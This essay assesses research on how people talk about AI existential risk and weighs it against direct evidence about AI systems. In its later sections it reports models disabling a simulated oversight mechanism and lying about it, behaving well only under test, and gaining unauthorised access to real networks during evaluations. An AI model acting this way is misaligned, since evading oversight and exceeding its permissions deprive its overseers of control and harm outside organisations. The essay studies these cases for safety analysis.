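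Showing that talk influenced a legislator is harder than showing that the legislator uses similar language. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, and argues that industry's talk of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how senators saw their role. One piece of evidence is a shared metaphor. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back in. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so these quotations can't show that Booker picked up the phrase from someone in the industry, though he may well have.

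Leach also argues that talk of future benefits drew attention away from present harms in these hearings, though two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are current concerns.

An experiment can establish the direction of influence. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports one in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information and some only described the organisation. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Legislators responded equally well to emails about ethics and emails about competition. According to The Living Library, the stories included rivalry with China and the wrongful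 arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

So stories about AI can affect what legislators look at. None of the emails was about extinction, but a researcher could add one that was. If offices that received it were then less likely to open a fact sheet on facial recognition, that would be evidence of distraction.

Parliamentary records would allow an easier test. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, draws on 1.5 million speeches and other contributions from January 2023 to April 2026. A researcher could check whether members talk less about jobs in the weeks after a prominent extinction warning. The records start after ChatGPT's release, though, so they can't show what debates were like before it.

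### Money and newspaper space

Existential-risk organisations have received a lot of money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one main argument for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million. To show that such donations took money from work on present harms, a researcher would need to know what the donors would otherwise have done with it. They might have funded research on algorithmic bias, but they might also have funded a hospital or kept the money.

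A better approach would be to follow funders with fixed AI research budgets and see whether their grants for work on bias or privacy shrink when their grants for existential risk grow. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work largely separately, but that could be true whether or not they compete for the same grants.

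*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics lead the debate more than politicians do. The study's starting proposal was that the debate has also become more concerned with risk, but a general rise in talk of risk could come from either kind.

Anyone who counts articles also has to decide what would count as distraction. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles on AI's present harms and none on extinction in one year, then 30 on present harms and 20 on extinction the next. Coverage of present harms has risen by half, but its share of the total has fallen from 100% to 60%. A critic of extinction talk could cite the share, and a defender could cite the number of articles. But the distraction claim is about how many articles on present harms the paper would have run if nobody had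 mentioned extinction, and neither figure shows this.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) try to state the most careful version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Their version has two premises. Premise 1 is that such talk has four effects, and premise 2 is that if it has these effects, it distracts from those harms.

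For each of the four effects they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen, and is extinction talk the cause? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, because investment could also help with present problems |
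| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent because they were already powerful, and academics and politicians signed the 2023 extinction statement too | Pushing for self-regulation could, but companies in many industries do that |
| AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of it, and Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" | It could, if the companies also played down present harms |
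| Political leaders concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | In principle, yes |

Swoboda and colleagues dispute premise 2, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that worry about extinction may even draw attention to other risks. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

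I think that judgement of the published evidence is right, but their own case has gaps. Premise 1 as worded requires all four effects, while a critic needs only one that does distract. Their evidence on companies is also weak. A chief executive's response to a scandal about biased images doesn't show what the company talks about in an ordinary month. De and colleagues' 75 company documents would have been better evidence, and those do cover existential risks alongside many others.

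They also point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept getting funding. But interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, and interest in ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril's before-and-after comparison has the same weakness in the other direction.

The critics' best example may be the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, because a summit has a limited agenda and this one emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, as climate summits deal with warming more than with habitat loss. The reply seems fair if governments then handle bias and privacy at home, which researchers could check country by country. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute,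 which has an interest in the answer.

### Whether official visions lock in a path

Bareis and Katzenbach's claim that national AI strategies help to lock in the futures they describe needs a different sort of evidence. A government that publishes a grand vision and then spends heavily on AI might have spent the money anyway. Suppose that country A presents AI as a race it must win, and its yearly spending rises from 100 million to 300 million. Country B is similar but has no such strategy, and its spending rises from 100 million to 250 million. The most that the vision could explain is the difference between the two increases:

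(300 − 100) − (250 − 100) = 50 million

Even this comparison assumes that the two countries' spending would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that country A didn't write the strategy because it had already decided to spend. The researcher should measure money spent, not money promised, because the promise is part of the vision. Countries without the race story may also be hard to find, since Bucher and colleagues found similar appeals to hope and fear across 21 countries. A researcher might have to compare countries that adopted the story early with those that adopted it late.

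A government is locked in if it stays on a path when it has good reason to leave, so higher spending alone isn't lock-in. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner on how this happens: early choices become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Researchers can therefore learn most from moments when a government might change course, such as after an election, a failed project or a technical surprise.

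ChatGPT was a surprise of this kind. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a German research centre's summary of a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, reports that the Parliament's narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024. Members kept describing AI as governable through coordinated regulation. This is some evidence that official ways of talking persist and that extinction talk did not take over the Parliament's agenda. But members may have kept these narratives because they still found them convincing, and policy can change a lot while the way people talk about AI stays the same.

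af Malmborg (2023), in *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy*, comes closer to a test by following the Commission from its initial communication on AI to a concrete proposal. This at least puts the stories and the policy in order of time. With only one institution, however, it is impossible to tell whether the Commission would have proposed much the same law with a different story.

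Other events count against a strong form of lock-in. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration began dismantling the Biden administration's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. If Kayser-Bril is right that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act within months of her speech, the EU's vision of regulated AI didn't constrain even the head of the Commission very much. The general idea of a race has lasted longer, but is compatible with very different policies.

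Some scholars make much stronger claims than this evidence allows. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* argues from case studies that stories are "central drivers" of AI law and policy. Case studies can show how a story might have shaped a law, but to show that stories are central, a researcher would also need cases in which officials told a powerful story and nothing came of it, as with the Swedish plans for negative emissions technologies.

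None of these studies compares how spending changed in countries that adopted a given vision with how it changed over the same period in countries that did not. Until somebody makes that comparison, "lock-in" is best treated as a hypothesis about why some policies last.

### Finding out what readers make of the texts

Neither Pérez-Urbina nor Bucher and colleagues officially make claims about effects on readers. Barkett also calls for reception research, which studies how audiences understand and respond to a text.

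Testing how readers respond to the chief executives' essays wouldn't be difficult. Barkett suggests that Amodei makes his vision more credible by first criticising people who talk like prophets. A researcher could give half the participants *Machines of Loving Grace* as published and the other half a version without that passage, then ask everyone how far they trust his predictions. If the two groups answered alike, the result would count against Barkett's claim about credibility, even if the description of the passage was accurate.

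The same method would work for talk of inevitability. One group could read Altman's "we'll get there" and another a version in which he says people could still decide against building superintelligence. The researcher would then ask both groups whether governments could stop its development, and ask again a month later. Some participants should also explain their answers in interviews, because a reader who finds the original essay pompous may come away more sceptical, and an average score could hide that.

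The choice of readers also matters. Most people will never read a national AI strategy or a chief executive's essay, but legislative staff, civil servants and journalists might, and the claims about policy are mainly about them. They are harder to recruit than volunteers on Prolific, but the experiment with state legislators shows that recruiting such readers is possible.

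## Judging what a study shows about the danger itself

Most discourse studies make no explicit claim about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers set the question aside, others hint at an answer through their choice of words, and a few argue for one. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) argue that the case for extinction risk from AI rests on a confusion about minds. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that the academic literature fails to make the danger plausible. If either argument worked, readers could also learn something about how likely extinction is from a study of how people talk about it.

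### Setting truth aside, and forgetting to

"Rather than asking whether the projections are accurate", Barkett asks which institutions would let people outside the AI companies contest them. That choice is legitimate. A sociologist can study how surgeons talk about an operation without knowing its death rate, as long as nobody later cites the study as evidence that the operation is safe.

It is hard, though, to study how people talk about AI without making assumptions about AI itself. Barkett writes that the two chief executives turn "a contingent set of technical and commercial decisions" into something that looks inevitable. This assumes that AI's development could have gone otherwise. Barkett also objects that the essays leave out futures in which AI develops at a different pace, an omission that matters much more if a different pace is achievable. Both assumptions may well be right, but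 they are about how AI can develop, which two essays can't establish.

The answer to Barkett's own question also depends on accuracy. If powerful AI is two years away, people who want to contest the companies' plans need an institution that can start working within two years, which probably rules out a new international agency.

Researchers who never discuss the danger can still imply a view of it with one word, such as "overhyped" or "myth". The implied view is harder to notice in "speculative", which can mean either unobserved or unlikely. The collapse of a dam that has stood for 50 years is speculative only in the first sense, and engineers still inspect the dam.

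Bareis and colleagues switch between these meanings. Early on, they say that nobody can prove or disprove futures in which AI escapes control. They conclude that such futures are not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritize, and call them speculative "wishful worries", D. C. Brock's phrase for problems it would be nice to have. But a lack of proof isn't enough to call a danger implausible if nobody can disprove it either.

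Readers can test a loaded word such as "hype" by replacing it with a neutral one. "Companies hype the risk of extinction" might become "companies often mention the risk of extinction". If the corpus supports only the second sentence, the study has no finding about the size of the risk.

### Why Westerstrand and colleagues think the argument is false

Westerstrand and colleagues use the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. According to Habermas, a person who speaks in good faith makes three claims at once:

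- truth: the things the statement takes for granted are so
- truthfulness: the speaker means it
- rightness: the statement fits the norms that apply to the situation

If any of the three fails, listeners may reject the statement as strategic, meaning the speaker is trying to get a result by something other than the better argument. This framework suits the subject because it requires the analyst to ask separately whether a warning is true and whether the speaker believes it.

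They apply it to what they call the Existential Threat Argument. According to this argument, AI that surpasses human intelligence is possible or even inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if people fail to control it. Their case against its truth goes roughly like this:

1. People who think AGI is possible assume that intelligence and self-consciousness come from physical processes in the brain. Engineers who reproduced the right processes would therefore get an intelligent machine. Westerstrand and colleagues call this assumption reductionism.
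2. Reductionism commits the mereological fallacy, which is the mistake of thinking that an account of something's parts explains the whole. For example, some neuroscientists write that brains see and reason, when it is people who do so.
3. Minds also depend on meaning, on having a body and on a life shared with others. Language models have none of these. They calculate which words are likely to appear together.
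4. The idea of a machine whose cognitive abilities exceed people's is therefore illogical, and the Existential Threat Argument has no scientific validity.

They borrow an illustration from Bennett and Hacker, who point out that poems consist of stanzas, not ink. They add their own by asking whether anyone could explain the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles.

These are good examples, but they don't support the conclusion. A poem doesn't consist of ink, yet a printer can produce one. Nobody could explain the 2008 crisis by tracking particles, yet a faulty trading program could help cause another crisis. At most, the examples show that a physical description can't replace a description in terms of meaning. Whether a machine can do what people use their minds for is a separate question.

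The claim that AGI requires reductionism is also doubtful. People often build things that work before they can explain them, as farmers did when they bred sheepdogs without a theory of the canine mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to produce, explains that today's models learn patterns from large amounts of data and that developers can't fully predict the resulting behaviour. A developer can train such a model without holding any view about consciousness.

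This also weakens a supporting argument. Westerstrand and colleagues cite philosophers in the tradition of Husserl and Heidegger to argue that there is little hope of creating AI through a "top-down, formalist approach", in which programmers write down the rules of thought. Those philosophers may have been right, but models that learn from examples are not built that way.

The mereological fallacy is the mistake of applying a word to a part when it applies only to the whole. If only a whole person can see, it is a mistake to say that a brain sees. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to say that a computer chip plans. This doesn't show that a complete system containing chips can't plan, just as it doesn't show that people can't see.

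Their third step, that language models understand nothing, may be correct. But their conclusion also requires that a machine without understanding can't outperform people at the tasks that matter. That is a prediction about performance, and AI systems now produce new mathematics, which counts against it.

### Danger without consciousness

To be dangerous, a machine must be able to do harmful things, and its behaviour must tend towards some result. It doesn't obviously need to be conscious. Westerstrand and colleagues mention the thermostat, a favourite example in AI textbooks, as a case of people treating an object as if it were alive, but it also illustrates the objection to their argument. A thermostat presumably experiences nothing, yet when somebody opens a window it turns up the heating until the room is back at 20 degrees. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the limited sense that it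 brings about the same result under different conditions. A system that was far better at this, and had access to computers, money and people willing to follow instructions, could do a lot of damage without experiencing anything.

Bengio and colleagues state that their definitions of dangerous abilities assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. They define deception, for example, as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". In their account, people could lose control of AI if systems were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity.

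Researchers can observe such behaviour without settling whether an AI model has a mind or understands what it is doing. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connection on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

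Westerstrand and colleagues could reply that the people who connect such systems to the world are the real danger. They compare AI with the atomic bomb, and write that if people put AI in charge of launching the bomb, "AI would be an existential risk". They therefore accept that an AI system could be part of how humanity ends, but disagree about who would be responsible. Responsibility is an important question for courts and legislators, but it doesn't change how many people the bomb would kill.

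### What they say about sincerity and values

Their evidence on truthfulness is a set of examples. Altman warned about existential risk while leading OpenAI, whose mission is to build AGI. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in his own AI company. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman called for regulation.

Their best example is a September 2023 speech to the United Nations in which Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the statement on extinction that hundreds of experts had signed and called it an "expert consensus". Westerstrand and colleagues are right to object, because a large number of signatures doesn't show that experts in general agree. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree greatly about how likely a loss of control is.

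The overall verdict on sincerity is much weaker. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the discourse "lacks truthfulness", even though they acknowledge that they can't see into speakers' minds, that they looked only at examples, and that some people who warn of extinction probably believe what they say. Only people can be insincere, so the charge doesn't fit an argument that thousands of people make for different reasons. Westerstrand and colleagues also treat the argument's supposed falsehood as a reason to wonder whether speakers believe it, although people often sincerely believe false things.

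On rightness, they connect the argument with longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, and with a Western legal tradition centred on individual freedom. They point out that workers in Kenya labelled data for ChatGPT for low pay, and that people in the Global South have little influence on the rules. These are serious complaints about how companies develop AI. But people can object to being killed without being longtermists or Westerners. Rejecting longtermism gives a reader a reason to spend less on preventing extinction, but it doesn't give them a reason to think extinction is less likely.

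### Eighty-one papers from two databases

Bareis and colleagues ask what academic authors assume when they write about AI escaping human control, and whether those assumptions are believable. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI".

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
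| Search results (159 from Scopus, 74 from Web of Science) | 233 |
| After removing 45 duplicates | 188 |
| After reading the abstracts | 110 |
| After reading the papers and dropping 29 that didn't fit | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each paper and filled in a shared coding sheet, a better safeguard than most studies in this field have. But they report their findings with phrases like "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader can't tell whether a problem affects 20 papers or 60. They published the list of papers, so someone else could count how many have each problem.

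The study finds that the authors it examines define AI loosely. Many compare machines with people, using the Turing test, games or benchmarks. Others define dangerous AI by inner states such as sentience or self-awareness, and one author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Authors often start with AI, then switch to AGI without explaining how one would lead to the other.

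This criticism is fair, and it also supports the objection to Westerstrand and colleagues. If danger doesn't depend on consciousness, authors who include consciousness in their definition of advanced AI make their case harder to defend. But Bareis and colleagues also mention papers that define advanced AI by what it can do, such as plan, persuade and hack. They criticise these papers for taking an engineering view, which is a less serious fault when the question is what a machine might do.

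Their second finding is that authors like to make numerical predictions about the future. Several papers cite a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another estimates a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. Two others suggest that using language models as agents could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make their authors look like experts and create pressure to act.

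When Bareis and colleagues tell policymakers not to give these futures priority, they are also estimating how likely the futures are, even though they avoid numbers. They are right that a figure like 0.05% looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge of the subject, but an estimate in words is harder to check. If somebody says 5%, critics can at least ask why it isn't 1% or 20%.

Third, they find that almost no authors discuss the chips, data, energy, money and politics that AI development depends on. One of the few exceptions they name is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that rapid growth in machine intelligence would run into hardware limits and falling research productivity.

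How much this omission matters depends on the argument. An author who predicts AGI within a few years needs to say where the chips and electricity will come from. That isn't necessary for arguing that superintelligent AI would be hard to control if somebody built it, just as an engineer can say that a bridge would collapse under a certain load without predicting the traffic. Discussing these resources could also make the danger look more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, although they say that shortages of data or energy could slow progress.

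### What the search left out

Bareis and colleagues chose these databases because they expected the strict standards for inclusion to ensure good arguments, but they found many bad ones. The standards were therefore a weaker check on the quality of arguments than they had expected, and they sensibly ask whether academic publishing rewards sensational claims.

The databases that Bareis and colleagues searched are a poor place to look for the strongest arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate this debate. They also admit that critics of existential risk "seem to publish elsewhere". If the search missed many of the critics, it probably also missed many of the stronger proponents.

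A paper had to focus on existential risk to qualify, so the search terms also exclude computer science papers that study why models pursue the wrong goal but never mention extinction. Bengio and colleagues describe one small experiment on this problem, which bears on the danger more directly than a prediction about machines that fear death. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and nobody could have seen this during training because both goals led to the same behaviour.

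The search also leaves out anything published after September 2024, including nearly all the evidence on models that can work for long periods without help.

To test the hypothesis more fairly, a researcher could ask ten of its strongest defenders to name the three best arguments for existential risk, wherever they were published, and ask ten critics to name the three best against it. The coding sheet that Bareis and colleagues used would work just as well on those arguments.

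### Whether weak papers show a weak hypothesis

People once believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria, which is how the disease got its name. The theory was wrong, but the marshes were still dangerous because mosquitoes that spread malaria bred in them. Showing that every treatise on bad air was confused would not have shown that it was safe to live by a marsh.

Similarly, 81 poor papers would give readers little reason to change their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. However, if capable people had searched hard for a good argument and found only bad ones, that would be some evidence that no good argument exists. That inference requires looking where the best arguments are likely to be, and this search did not cover those sources.

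Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a list of questions for judging writing about existential risk. The list is useful, but its questions test different things.

| Question, in shortened form | What the answer tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Does the author infer broad abilities from games and benchmarks? | Whether the evidence for the system's capability is good |
| Does the author discuss chips, energy, ownership and regulation? | Whether a forecast with a date is believable |
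| Does the author define AI by consciousness or sentience? | Whether the argument includes a premise it may not need |
| Does the author use images of rupture and acceleration? | How the text tries to affect its readers |
| Does the author gain from attention to the risk? | How much weight to give the author's word |

Only the first two bear directly on the hazard. Whether an author uses calm language or earns anything from it doesn't settle whether the author is right.

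### What discounting a warning does to the probability

Many non-experts worry about AI mainly because experts do. A study that shows why experts issue warnings is therefore relevant to them, and a calculation shows how much it should change their level of worry.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real. Suppose also that expert warnings like the ones we see would be three times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. The reader can use the same odds calculation as for companies' sincerity. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

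Now suppose a good study shows that the warnings are largely self-interested. The experts would have said much the same thing even if the danger weren't real, so the warnings are only 1.2 times as likely if it is. The odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. The study has removed most of the warnings' effect, and the reader's estimate is almost back to 10%.

| How many times likelier the warnings are if the danger is real | Result for a reader who starts at 10% | Result for a reader who starts at 50% |
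|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 55% |
| 1 (the warnings show nothing) | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 44% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any starting point. Someone who, before hearing any warnings, thought the danger was as likely as not should still think so after learning that all the warnings were worthless. Discourse research can't show who has the better starting point, because that depends on arguments and evidence about AI.

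Warnings should lower a reader's initial estimate of the danger only if they are more likely when the danger is unreal than when it is real. A company with a dangerous product might stay quiet for fear of lawsuits, as tobacco companies did, while a company with a harmless one might call it frighteningly powerful to impress investors. Showing that warnings are profitable doesn't show that AI companies behave this way. A critic would need further evidence, such as a comparison of the companies' public statements with their private test results.

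It also matters whose warnings the study covers. Suppose the factor of three came from two independent sources, with executives contributing a factor of 1.2 and scientists with no stake in the companies contributing 2.5 (1.2 × 2.5 = 3). If a study shows that the executives' warnings are worthless as evidence, the scientists' warnings still count, and the reader's estimate should fall only from 25% to about 22%. Most studies of companies could support at most a correction of this size, because they include few texts by outsiders.

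### When a study of talk does bear on the danger

Studies of texts can correct the evidence that people rely on, for example by showing how many of their sources are independent. Discourse researchers routinely trace who cites whom, and Bareis and colleagues name four papers that cite the same expert survey. A reader might start at 10% and treat these papers as four separate forecasts, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Together they would multiply the odds by about 5, which takes the reader to 36%. If all four simply repeat the survey, the odds should be multiplied by only 1.5, which takes the reader to about 14%.

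Another way is to trace how a claim loses its qualifications as it is repeated. In November 2026 the independent evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary leaves out that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than much real work. A reader who knows only the news version will probably overestimate what METR found.

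Talk can also contribute to a danger. Bengio and colleagues write that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. If constant talk of a race adds to that pressure, it makes an accident more likely. Showing this would take evidence of that effect, such as records of companies cutting safety tests because they believed a rival was close.

Critics also reply, rightly, that it matters who gets to define a danger whether or not the danger is real. For example, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. That choice affects what ministers read about. Similarly, Anthropic wrote its own early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from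 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but think it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Questions about authority like these become more urgent if the danger is real, because a company that sets its own threshold badly could then do enormous harm. But critics who say that the reality of the danger doesn't matter can't also recommend moving attention from extinction to present problems, because whether that is good advice depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Westerstrand and colleagues and Bareis and colleagues both recommend this shift.

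### Evidence about the systems themselves

Evidence about the hazard is very different from evidence about discourse. Bengio and colleagues assess how far current systems meet each of the three conditions for losing control. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers when asked about it. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model might behave well only during tests.

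In the same report, however, the worrying behaviour appeared mostly in artificial settings, and models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control, partly because they couldn't work on their own for long enough. That conclusion is already old because it rests on evidence from before December 2025.

Models have since gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models did this to other organisations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The incidents are good evidence of the models' abilities but weaker evidence of how they tend to behave, because a model that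 believed the instructions had reason to think its targets were fake.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. The search was large, but it could only find misbehaviour that left signs of internet access, and it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

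A case about the danger can also be an explicit argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case that misaligned models pose little risk into eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the company might be wrong, for example if models notice tests more often than the company believes. A critic can dispute one claim and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is much harder to do with a chief executive's essay.

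Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

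If limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, the speed of improvement matters a great deal. METR tried to measure it for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), spending eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 staff and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

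The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. It also measures how fast models improve, not how dangerous they are, since a company could make rapid progress and still keep its models under control.

Even so, it tests one of the disputed premises. Thorstad expected falling research productivity to hold AI back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. One company's results over one year can't show that growth will continue for long, which is what Thorstad doubts most. But they are the right kind of evidence for settling the matter, and analyzing either side's wording can't replace them.

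Direct evidence also has serious gaps. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report how well their models do on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to pass those tests.

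Outsiders also can't check all of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about acceleration, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to take METR's word for that part, so the questions discourse researchers ask about any speaker become useful again. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed the redactions and described the important ones. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR completely should treat the 1.9 figure as rough.
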